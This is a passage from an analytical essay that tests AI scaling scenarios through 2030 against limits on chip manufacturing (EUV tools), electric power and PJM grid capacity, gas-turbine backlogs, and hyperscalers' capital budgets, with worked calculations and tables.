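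Chip makers must also agree to reallocate capacity. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity after demand for its AI models jumped in late 2025, and TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to CPU makers, because it considers their growth more stable than that of AI chips. An analyst who assumes that AI will get every tool in 2030 is also assuming that AI buyers will outbid all other customers and that chip makers will accept the risk of depending on a single market.

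AI companies can also take over AI chips that others already use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates from this that it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, depending on how long installation takes, so these three companies used an estimated 20% to 30% of the total. The share is probably still under half if the leading AI laboratories at Google and Meta are included. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

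In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This immediately raised Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total. Rental prices for AI chips have risen by about 30% this year, which suggests that few chips are idle. Chip supply can therefore allow a growth rate for one company's training run that would be impossible for the whole industry.

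### How fast the supply has grown

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that doubles it every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers have grown quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's custom AI chips, doubled its shipments from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

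Combining this trend with the EUV calculation gives a date when the trend would require more chips than EUV tools could make. New chips needed about 18 gigawatts in 2025. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the pace Shiller estimates, the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. The table compares that power with the gigawatts of chips that the EUV tools installed at the start of each year could make, at 3.5 tools per gigawatt. It uses ASML's July plans, including a 2028 increase that the company was still investigating, and assumes output of 110 tools a year after 2028.

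| Year | Power needed for new chips if the trend holds (gigawatts) | Ceiling with all tools making AI chips | Ceiling with half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 79 | 39 |
| 2027 | 57 | 97 | 49 |
| 2028 | 103 | 121 | 61 |
| 2029 | 183 | 153 | 76 |
| 2030 | 327 | 184 | 92 |

The trend reaches the ceiling in 2029 if every tool makes AI chips, and in 2027 if only half do. If Patel's wafer count is too high, as the 2025 figures suggest, the ceilings rise by nearly 40%, but the trend reaches each one only a year later. As with Hubbert's oil peak, growth is so fast that an error in the ceiling has little effect on the date.

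A scenario that extends the 2.5-fold trend to 2030 would need almost 1.8 times as much chip-making capacity as the table allows, even if nobody made any other advanced chips. Faster tools, better chip designs, and a larger expansion by ASML, if it started soon, could each cover some of the shortfall. The scenario is possible, but its author should say which of these changes will happen. A scenario that ends in 2027 doesn't need this explanation if chipmakers can use somewhat more than half of the tools for AI chips.

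### A chip test that failed

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (July 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about near-term growth. It tested whether the world could make enough chips to fill the data centres that American utilities were expecting. The consultancy prepared the report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group concerned that households would pay for power plants and gas pipelines that data centres never used.

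1. *Add up the forecasts.* Grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US electricity system expected data-centre demand to rise from just under 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 65 in 2030, an increase of 57 gigawatts. Where a forecaster gave a range, London Economics International used the low end.
2. *Estimate the power per chip.* The consultancy took the rated power of the most efficient AI chip of 2023 and raised it by about 3% a year, because chips have been drawing more power per square millimetre. It assumed that 59% of a data centre's computing equipment load goes to the chips and multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 for cooling and losses. For a 700-watt H100, this gives 700 × 1.03² / 0.59 × 1.2, or just over 1,500 watts in 2025. The figure passes 1,750 watts by 2030.
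3. *Convert the demand into chips.* Dividing each year's growth in demand by the power per chip gives an average of 5.8 million chips a year.
4. *Estimate world production.* Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data-centre chips in 2023. London Economics International let this number grow by 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year until 2028 and 7.6% after that. The average is 10.7% a year, and production reaches 7.9 million chips in 2030.

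Between 2025 and 2030, the world would make about 39 million chips, enough for 63 gigawatts. The United States would need 57 gigawatts' worth, or 90% of the world's supply. London Economics International concluded that the forecasts were not credible, because the United States had accounted for slightly less than half of world demand.

London Economics International's estimate of 63 gigawatts turned out to be far too low. For 2025 alone, its projection implies about 5.1 million chips and 7.7 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's data imply about 18 gigawatts. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover overheads, while the consultancy multiplies it by about 2. With the consultancy's multiplier, the chips sold in 2025 still come to about 15 gigawatts, nearly double the 7.7 it projected. If the trend has held through 2026, two years of shipments come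 to about 50 gigawatts, and the total will pass 63 early in 2027, almost four years ahead of the consultancy's schedule. Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, more than a third of the growth that utilities had forecast for the six years.

The error was in the growth rate in step 4. London Economics International took it from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, including revenue, wafer capacity and factory sales. It chose rates near the top of those forecasts and considered this cautious, since more chips would make the utilities' forecasts easier to meet. But AI chips used only about 11% of advanced wafers in 2024, so their output could grow many times faster than the industry's by taking capacity from other products. An industry's growth rate limits one product only if that product's share is fixed or already close to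 100%. AI chips did use close to 100% of two inputs, packaging and HBM, but the supply of both was growing much faster than 10% a year.

The starting figure was also too small because it left out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of more than 3 million, which is close to the consultancy's entire starting figure for 2023. The consultancy also held the amount of silicon per chip constant, while Nvidia moved from one large processor die in the H100 to two in Blackwell. Counting units therefore understated both the chips' computing power and the electricity they needed.

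The consultancy calculated that more than 6 million chips would be needed in 2025. Because 3.85 million had shipped in 2023, it concluded that even near-term forecasts of demand were too high. But the gap could equally have meant that chip output was about to jump. Shipments in 2024 and early 2025, measured in computing power, would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

The sponsor's interest is a reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't explain the error well. In steps 1 and 2, the consultancy mostly chose values that made its conclusion harder to reach. An analyst working for a utility could have made the same mistake in step 4.

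The method is still sound, because US data centres cannot install more chips than the world makes, less those that other countries buy. The conclusion that developers will not build every data centre they have announced also holds, but the evidence for it is duplicate connection requests, not the chip count. The claim that utilities' forecasts exceeded what chip makers could supply no longer holds, because on the trend and ceilings in the table above, world output from 2025 to 2030 would be nearly ten times the 57 gigawatts.

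The same test still counts against much larger totals when it uses a better estimate of maximum chip supply. From 2027 to 2030, EUV tools could make chips for about 555 gigawatts if the tools made nothing else. Using Smith and colleagues' ratio of one half, the 1,066 gigawatts of US connection requests would need about 533 gigawatts of chips. American data centres would have to take 96% of the world's potential output over those four years, a larger share than the one London Economics International rejected.

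## Testing a scenario against electric power

The 533 gigawatts of chips behind requests to connect to America's grid would draw more electricity than the country's power stations produced on average in 2023, which is enough to reject a scenario of that size. Most AI scenarios need far less, and their feasibility depends on whether a particular region can supply the power at the hour of highest demand.

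### Energy, average power, peak demand and firm capacity

Annual energy divided by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power. Peak demand is the most power that customers draw at any moment. Firm capacity is the power that suppliers can rely on when the grid is under the most strain, after allowing for breakdowns and weather.

The table converts an International Energy Agency forecast for all the world's data centres in 2030, quoted in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

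| Quantity | Value in 2030 | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual energy | 945 terawatt-hours | The forecast itself |
| Average power | 108 gigawatts | Divide by 8,760 hours |
| Peak demand | 135 gigawatts | Assume that data centres average 80% of their peak |
| Firm capacity | 127 gigawatts, from 162 gigawatts of installed plant | Apply the planning rules of PJM for 2028 |

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States and serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. It requires enough plant to keep the risk of a shortage to about one day in ten years, and calculates the requirement as follows:

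firm capacity required = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average credit per plant

*27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) gives a peak demand of 164,579 megawatts, a reserve margin of 20% and an average credit of 77.2% for the year beginning in June 2027. Together these imply a firm capacity requirement of about 152,400 megawatts. This is below the peak because PJM requires 20% more installed capacity than peak demand but counts that capacity at only 77% of its rated output. An analyst who compares PJM's firm capacity directly with its peak demand will therefore find a shortage even in a year when PJM meets its own standard.

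### Why national totals mislead

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. When they can't, the operator cuts off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. *Photons = Tokens* puts US generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts and output in 2023 at 4,178 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 477 gigawatts. A forecast can't count all of the other 770 gigawatts as available for AI, because they include solar farms at night, wind farms in calm weather, plants under repair, and plants that the grid needs on the hottest afternoons.

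New solar farms and batteries also add less firm capacity than their ratings suggest. All the solar farms in a region produce at roughly the same hours, so each new one helps less than the last, and the hours of greatest risk move towards the evening. A four-hour battery can cover a shortage of up to four hours, so once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year in the United States. It forecasts that the country's firm capacity, from all sources, will grow by only about 15 gigawatts a year, rising to 20 or more by 2030.

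Location matters as much as timing. Chen and colleagues project the 2030 demand of six companies' data centres as a share of each region's generation. The share approaches half in Ireland, exceeds a quarter in Oregon, and stays below a tenth in Texas. This ratio is a rough guide because it ignores other developers, many of whom are building in Texas, and imports, which matter for a state like Virginia that belongs to PJM. But imports are limited too. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) notes that late transmission upgrades have significantly affected how much power the Virginia and mid-Atlantic zones can import.

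A data centre also needs its own connection. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a utility may promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it can't get the transformers and high-voltage breakers in time. The utility often pays no penalty for this, even when the developer has committed large sums. A scenario that relies on grid power in 2028 therefore requires the equipment to be on order already, in addition to a signed agreement.

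### Turbines and lead times

Most new firm capacity in the near term would have to come from gas, and three manufacturers make the largest gas turbines. In the summer of 2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations, Siemens Energy had 69, and Mitsubishi had 35 for its large models, according to Jaffe (2026). GE Vernova's total was about 50 gigawatts in May 2025, according to figures in Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025).

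GE Vernova's figures for one quarter follow the stock equation. The company began with 100 gigawatts under contract, signed 20 and shipped 3, which gives 117. The reported total is 116, a difference due to rounding. At 3 gigawatts a quarter, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company plans to raise production to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. If output rises steadily to that level, the backlog lasts until the second half of 2031. This fits the company's schedule, as Martucci's (2026) *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* reports that it is now taking reservations for 2031.

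Many of these turbines will never power a data centre. In May 2025 only about a third of GE Vernova's reservations had any link to data centres, and in November 2026 data-centre operators made up a fifth of its roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Patel describes how some buyers reserved turbines early to resell them at a profit, so a backlog, like a connection queue, can contain speculative orders. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that more turbines have recently come up for resale.

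Turbines and the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid each take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months in the past. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a new gas plant takes at least four years, including permits and construction, and that the most efficient type takes up to six. Charles River Associates, a consultancy that prepares data-centre forecasts for PJM, finds that recent projects took about 36 months from turbine order to operation, though this probably leaves out the planning before the order. On either estimate, a plant not ordered by December 2026 will not supply power before the end of 2029.

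### The shortfall in PJM

PJM holds auctions in which power-plant owners commit capacity for a future year. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's whole region fell short of the capacity requirement in the last two auctions, which had not happened in any earlier auction.

| Gigawatts, except where stated | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164.6 | 166.0 |
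| Firm capacity required | 152.4 | 156.0 |
| Firm capacity secured | 145.9 | 149.2 |
| Shortfall | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Reserve margin, against a target of 20% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| New, upgraded and reactivated plants | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The requirement rose by 3.6 gigawatts between the two years, but the forecast peak rose by 1.4. Most of the increase in the requirement came from a change in the average credit per plant, from 77.2% to about 78.3%. The same change raised the firm capacity that existing plants could offer, which means much of the apparent gain in supply is also an accounting effect. The reserve margin, which compares installed capacity with peak demand, barely changed.

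PJM says it may still be able to serve its customers in 2028 despite the shortage, but with thinner reserves and a higher risk of cutting people off in extreme conditions. A scenario that adds data centres in PJM that year is therefore possible if regulators accept that risk. Reserve margins are policy limits, and regulators can relax them much faster than anyone can build a power plant.

S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026) reports that Charles River Associates expects the gap to widen to about 30 gigawatts in the early 2030s. The consultancy's figures for turbine orders show why PJM can't close it quickly. The United States placed about 42% of the world's orders in 2025, and PJM's region placed about 12% of the US orders, or 5% of the world total. If it had the same share of the three manufacturers' backlog of 220 gigawatts, it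 would receive 11 gigawatts over the next several years, about a third of the gap.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimate in *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. They get the growth in power from three other growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

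Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. Training runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, but many now last more than 100 days and developers want to move on to the next model, so Epoch AI assumes that runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year from now on. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in compute by 1.4 for chip efficiency and 1.15 for run length gives 2.8-fold growth in power each year. Epoch AI's range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold, and the low end is the rate at which the power of training clusters has grown.

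Power that grows 2.2-fold a year increases about 50-fold in five years, and power that grows 2.9-fold a year increases about 200-fold. The largest runs had passed 100 megawatts when Epoch AI made its forecast, so starting near that level gives roughly the published range. The high end is about four times the low end because a modest difference in the yearly rate compounds over five years.

If training runs stop getting longer, the equation doesn't determine which other term adjusts. Developers could build bigger clusters, which would push power towards 16 gigawatts, or accept slower growth in compute. The estimate is of the power that training runs would require and doesn't account for limits on supply. Epoch AI says this much power may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The lower end matches the capacity of sites that companies have already announced and is close to the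 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI considered possible in its 2024 study of scaling.

A single 16-gigawatt site would draw power equal to a tenth of PJM's peak demand, but developers can split a training run between sites, as Google DeepMind has already done. For the grid as a whole, total AI capacity matters more than the size of any one site. Epoch AI considers more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, including more than 50 in the United States if the country keeps half of the world total.

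### Whether power will hold AI back

Both sides of this dispute expect American grids to run short. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who include Patel, define grid headroom as firm supply minus peak demand and required reserves, and expect the US total to turn negative by 2027. The two sides disagree about whether data centres can get power in other ways.

Charles River Associates doubts that higher prices can close the gap quickly. Its project director, Margarita Patria, told PJM's forecasters in August 2026 that the gap was "not simply a price equation", because offering more money doesn't produce turbines in the short term. She expected some demand to move to other regions, some projects to grow more slowly, and some developers to generate their own power.

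Patel thinks on-site generation will be enough. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, and only three make the large, efficient turbines with long waiting lists. Data centres can also run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines or fuel cells. These cost more and burn more gas, but AI companies can afford them. An H100 with its overheads draws about 1.7 kilowatts, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 12 cents an hour. Patel puts the full cost of owning and running the chip at $1.40 an hour. He says on-site equipment can cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds about $3,400 per chip, or 8 cents an hour over five years.

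AI companies have also become less strict about reliability, and reliability used to be the grid's main advantage. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's own AI data centres aim to run 99% of the time, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. This lets Meta leave out the backup generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt.

Patel also argues that the grid has large reserves that it uses for only a few hours a year. If batteries or extra plants covered those hours, he says, data centres could use 20% of the grid. His interviewer put this at 200 gigawatts by taking the grid to be about one terawatt, which is close to the total capacity of American power plants. Twenty per cent of average output is only 95 gigawatts, and 20% of peak demand is between the two. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate more cautiously that "tens of GWs" could become available if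 data centres cut their use for a limited number of hours a year. They expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow this.

The record for 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions:

- *Growth continued.* In June 2026 Patel's firm expected the United States to add 21 gigawatts of data-centre capacity during the year, close to his own estimate in March. Most American data centres still ran on grid power. But a forecast made in June is not a count of completed connections, and developers were using up headroom that the same firm expects to be gone in 2027.
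- *Higher prices have brought little new supply so far.* PJM's auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for 2025/26 and then to $325, the legal maximum, for 2028/29. Only half a gigawatt of new and upgraded plant entered the last auction. Raising the maximum would have brought in at most another 1.3 gigawatts from the plants on offer. However, PJM held this auction about 23 months before the year it covers, instead of the usual three years or more, and it admits that the price cap can discourage investment. A plant that takes four years to build could not have responded in time anyway.
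- *Some on-site power comes from existing plants.* Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 gigawatts of Texas projects in which data centres take power from a neighbouring plant, mostly one that already served the grid. Amazon's project at the Comanche Peak nuclear station accounts for 1.2 gigawatts and reaches full size only in 2032. These deals reallocate power, and other customers have to replace what the data centres take.
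- *Other on-site projects do add supply.* Meta designed its Ohio campus, in PJM's territory, never to connect to the grid. Another company, Nebius, is using ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey.

So power did not stop the build-out in these two years, but that is weak evidence about the much larger amounts forecast for 2030. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add 84 gigawatts in the United States that year. If the grid gains 20 gigawatts of firm capacity and data centres get all of it, on-site generation still has to supply 64. Patel's interviewer cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three large turbine makers can produce 60 gigawatts a year for the whole world. If the United States gets the same share of these as it had of 2025 orders, it will receive about 25 gigawatts, and utilities will want much of that. Makers of engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines, along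 with solar panels and batteries, would have to provide most of the rest. Patel says these makers have hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres, but orders are weaker evidence than deliveries.

Patel agrees with the sceptics that labour could also slow construction. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would take more than 400,000 workers, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects manufacturers to assemble more of each data centre in Asian factories, which would reduce the workforce needed on site.

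A scenario with 20 to 30 gigawatts of new American data centres in 2027 therefore seems feasible, though some will open late or run on expensive generators. A scenario with more than 80 gigawatts in 2030 needs a named source for the 60 or so that the grid can't provide. Demand from chip supply alone doesn't guarantee that this power will exist.

### From AI workers to gigawatts

All these forecasts start from the data centres that companies plan to build. An analyst can also start from the amount of work a scenario assumes AI will do. Suppose that by 2030 AI systems do as much work as one billion people working 250 days a year.

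1. *Tokens per workday.* Examples of financial analysis by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 suggest 7 to 30 million tokens for work that would take a person eight hours. Take 12 million.
2. *Energy per token.* Assume that a million tokens cost the customer $1.40, that the provider spends 60% of this on running the service, and that electricity makes up 12% of that expense. This leaves 10 cents for electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it buys about 1.7 kilowatt-hours.
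3. *Energy per workday.* Multiplying the two gives about 20 kilowatt-hours.
4. *Total.* One billion workers for 250 days need about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 575 gigawatts.

The data centres in this scenario would draw an average of 575 gigawatts, which is 16% of the world's average electricity generation in 2025 and more than the United States generates on average. If they used half of their connection capacity, as Smith and colleagues assume, they would need 1,150 gigawatts of connections.

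*Photons = Tokens* provides a physical estimate for checking the second step. It puts energy use at 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, depending on model size, with 0.5 as a middle value. The price method gives more than three times that middle value, even though much of what an AI agent processes is stored text that it rereads, which should take less energy than writing new text. Price may therefore be a poor guide to energy use. The table changes one assumption at a time.

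| Assumption changed | Energy (terawatt-hours a year) | Average power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 575 |
| 0.5 million tokens per workday | 210 | 24 |
| 7 million tokens per workday | 2,900 | 340 |
| 30 million tokens per workday | 12,600 | 1,440 |
| 70 million tokens per workday | 29,400 | 3,360 |
| 0.1 kilowatt-hours per million tokens | 300 | 34 |
| 0.5 kilowatt-hours per million tokens | 1,500 | 170 |
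| 2 kilowatt-hours per million tokens | 6,000 | 680 |

The answer depends most on the number of tokens per workday. Its range, from half a million to 70 million, changes the answer 140-fold, while the range for energy per token changes it 20-fold. Tokens per workday is also the number with the least data. Financial analysis may be unusually easy for AI agents, because software can split it into small steps and check the results. Harder work may need more context, more checking and more failed attempts, which also use electricity. The relevant measure is tokens per piece of work that a customer accepts, which companies rarely publish.

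The same calculation gives the largest token count that the power supply allows. World electricity generation has never grown by more than about 1,500 terawatt-hours in a year. If it grows by 1,000 a year for four years and AI gets all the growth, 4,000 terawatt-hours are available in 2030. The scenario then fits only if AI systems use fewer than about 9.5 million tokens per workday at 1.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or 32 million at 0.5. The first limit is within the observed range of 7 to 30 million and the second is just above it, so available power doesn't rule out the scenario. If chips became 40% more efficient each year, the requirement would fall from 5,000 to about 1,300 terawatt-hours, an average of 150 gigawatts. That is still more than the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030.

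## Testing a scenario against capital budgets

In the scenario of a billion AI workers, the data centres draw an average of 575 gigawatts and would cost more than $20 trillion to build at 2026 prices. Money is a softer limit than electricity, because a company short of cash can borrow or sell shares as long as investors agree. But a company can spend only the cash it has, earns or raises, so an analyst can calculate how much investors would have to supply.

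### Sources and uses of cash

A company's cash balance gives an accounting identity:

capital expenditure = operating cash flow + net borrowing + new equity + cash drawn down − payouts − other investments

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Operating cash flow is what customers pay minus what the business costs to run. Payouts are dividends and share buybacks. Simpler versions of the identity leave out the last term, purchases of other companies or stakes in them, but these purchases have become large.

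The filing for the second quarter of 2026 by Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, contains every term.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Borrowing, minus repayments | 13.0 | 51.0 |
| New shares sold | 0 | 49.6 |
| Stakes in subsidiaries sold | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| **Total sources** | **77.3** | **189.2** |
| Capital expenditure | 39.6 | 80.6 |
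| Acquisitions | 0.4 | 33.7 |
| Stakes in private companies, net | 1.4 | 20.4 |
| Tradable securities, net | −1.1 | 9.8 |
| Share buybacks | 28.3 | 0 |
| Dividends | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Payments tied to employees' shares | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Other | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Added to cash | −2.4 | 25.2 |
| **Total uses** | **77.3** | **189.2** |

Alphabet's operating cash flow still slightly exceeded its capex in the first half of 2026. The company also raised about $100 billion from lenders and shareholders and used a similar sum for acquisitions, private stakes, securities and a larger cash balance. The accounting identity doesn't show which funds paid for which uses. Alphabet would have needed less outside money without the acquisitions and none without the data centres.

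Ending buybacks freed $28 billion compared with a year earlier, but a company can do that only once. Profit is also a poor guide to available cash. Alphabet reported net income of $174.8 billion for the half-year, but most of it came from $135.8 billion of gains on its investments, and those gains bring in cash only when it sells the investments. The capex figure also lags behind deliveries. At the end of June, Alphabet had received $29.1 billion of buildings and equipment it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year before.

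In the third quarter, Alphabet's capex of $51.4 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $42.3 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, which together are about four and a half times the gap. Part of the gap may be temporary. Operating income rose by 30%, but unpaid customer bills, tax payments and growing inventory, including AI chip systems for sale, absorbed cash.

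Amazon's gap is larger. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year earlier, but free cash flow (operating cash flow minus net capex) of −$42.4 billion. Net capex was therefore about $211 billion, and Amazon had to fund a fifth of it from outside its operations.

### Which term must grow by 2030

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending by the four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months fell by 70%, to $62 billion. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion of capex in 2027 is likely, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also projects more than $1 trillion for the largest cloud companies.

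The four companies' operating cash flow is their capex plus their free cash flow. Their capex was about $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and probably about $125 billion in the quarter before that. Adding the $62 billion of free cash flow gives roughly $700 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Fitzgerald counts some leased equipment as capex although the companies pay for it over time.

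The next table assumes that this cash flow grows by 20% a year, which is between Amazon's recent 29% and Alphabet's 13% over the first nine months of 2026. On the slower path, capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows by 16% a year. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs projection with that growth rate, in which yearly AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. On the faster path, capex keeps growing by almost 60% a year, its average rate over the three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, when it quadrupled by Epoch AI's count.

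| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex, slower path | Gap | Capex, faster path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 700 | 730 | 30 | 730 | 30 |
| 2027 | 840 | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 | 320 |
| 2028 | 1,010 | 1,160 | 150 | 1,840 | 830 |
| 2029 | 1,210 | 1,340 | 130 | 2,920 | 1,710 |
| 2030 | 1,450 | 1,560 | 110 | 4,640 | 3,190 |

Investors could probably fill the gaps on the slower path, since Alphabet alone raised about $140 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But if cash flow grew by only 13% a year, the gap would widen every year and reach about $420 billion in 2030.

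On the faster path, either outside finance would have to reach $3.2 trillion in a single year or operating cash flow would also have to grow almost 60% a year. None of the other terms is large enough to close the gap. At the end of June, Alphabet had $242 billion in cash and tradable securities, but a third of that was in SpaceX shares it could not yet freely sell, and a company can spend its reserves only once. A scenario on the faster path is therefore a forecast about revenue, and its author should say who the customers are and what they will pay.

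Capex plans can also leave out part of the spending. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns and will fund 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply about $33 billion that won't appear in Meta's capex, and the rent will reduce Meta's operating cash flow. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that haven't started. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that these commitments stretch past 2031. They equal about six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow, though they also cover energy and parts for chip systems that Alphabet will sell.

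Money doesn't always set the pace. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

### What a gigawatt costs

An analyst needs a price per gigawatt to compare a budget with a scenario in gigawatts, and can easily choose the wrong one. For example, Patel's interviewer divided the $600 billion of capex that the four companies were expected to spend in 2026 by the yearly price of renting a gigawatt of AI computing, $10 to $13 billion. He got close to 50 gigawatts (46 at $13 billion). The United States was adding only about 20 gigawatts that year, so he inferred that the rest of the money was paying for later years.

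Most of the difference comes from dividing capex by rent. A customer pays rent every year, while capex buys equipment once, and that equipment runs for several years. Dividing $600 billion of capex by annual rent per gigawatt therefore gives the number of gigawatts the money could rent for a single year. Estimating how many gigawatts a company could build requires dividing by the construction cost per gigawatt instead.

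Patel's figures imply a rough construction cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, which is his estimate of about $1 trillion in 2026 spending across the whole supply chain divided by 20 gigawatts. At that price, $600 billion would pay for 12 gigawatts.

This price is probably too high, because some of the $1 trillion paid for later years. Google, for example, was making deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and paying for the construction of data centres due in 2027. Builders had also paid for part of the 2026 capacity in 2025, but when construction grows quickly, the payments for future years are larger. Suppose that builders pay 60% of the cost in the year a data centre opens, 30% the year before and 10% two years before. Suppose also that additions grow by about 40% a year, the rate that takes SemiAnalysis's American forecast from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. Then the payments made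 in 2026 cover

0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 28 + 0.1 × 40 = 24.4 gigawatts

and the cost is $41 billion per gigawatt. The 60/30/10 split is a guess, but any split with substantial prepayment lowers the price. The $1 trillion also includes suppliers' spending on their own factories and some projects outside the United States, so the true cost could be lower still.

Patel puts the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, including electricity. One gigawatt supports about 590,000 of these chips at 1.7 kilowatts each, so owning and running them all for five years costs $36 billion. If customers pay $2 an hour per chip, the yearly rent is $10.3 billion, which is inside the interviewer's range. The construction cost is therefore consistent with the rent, provided that the analyst compares it with several years of rent.

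At $41 to $50 billion per gigawatt, Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt every week would cost $2.1 to $2.6 trillion a year. The 84 new gigawatts that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the United States in 2030 would cost $3.4 to $4.2 trillion. On the slower path, the four companies would spend $1.56 trillion that year. If spending by the rest of the supply chain stayed in the same proportion to theirs as in 2026, the total would be $2.6 trillion, enough for 52 to 63 gigawatts worldwide. Reaching 84 gigawatts in the United States would therefore require faster growth in spending or a much lower price per gigawatt.

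For companies that rent computing capacity, the yearly price per gigawatt is the one to use. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion. At $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt per year, that pays for 3 to 4 gigawatts. If OpenAI met Altman's goal of adding 52 gigawatts a year entirely by renting, its yearly rent would rise by $520 to $680 billion each year.

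Patel's estimates for Anthropic suggest how much revenue such rents would require. He expected $60 billion of additional revenue to require about $40 billion of computing, or two thirds of that revenue. At that ratio, OpenAI would need to add at least $780 billion of yearly revenue each year to meet Altman's goal. For comparison, Amazon hopes that Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, will reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years.

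### Imported servers and economic growth

Capex also appears in the national accounts, where its contribution to GDP depends on where the equipment comes from. When an American company buys a $100 million server system from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP doesn't change, but the purchase widens the external deficit in the sectoral balances.

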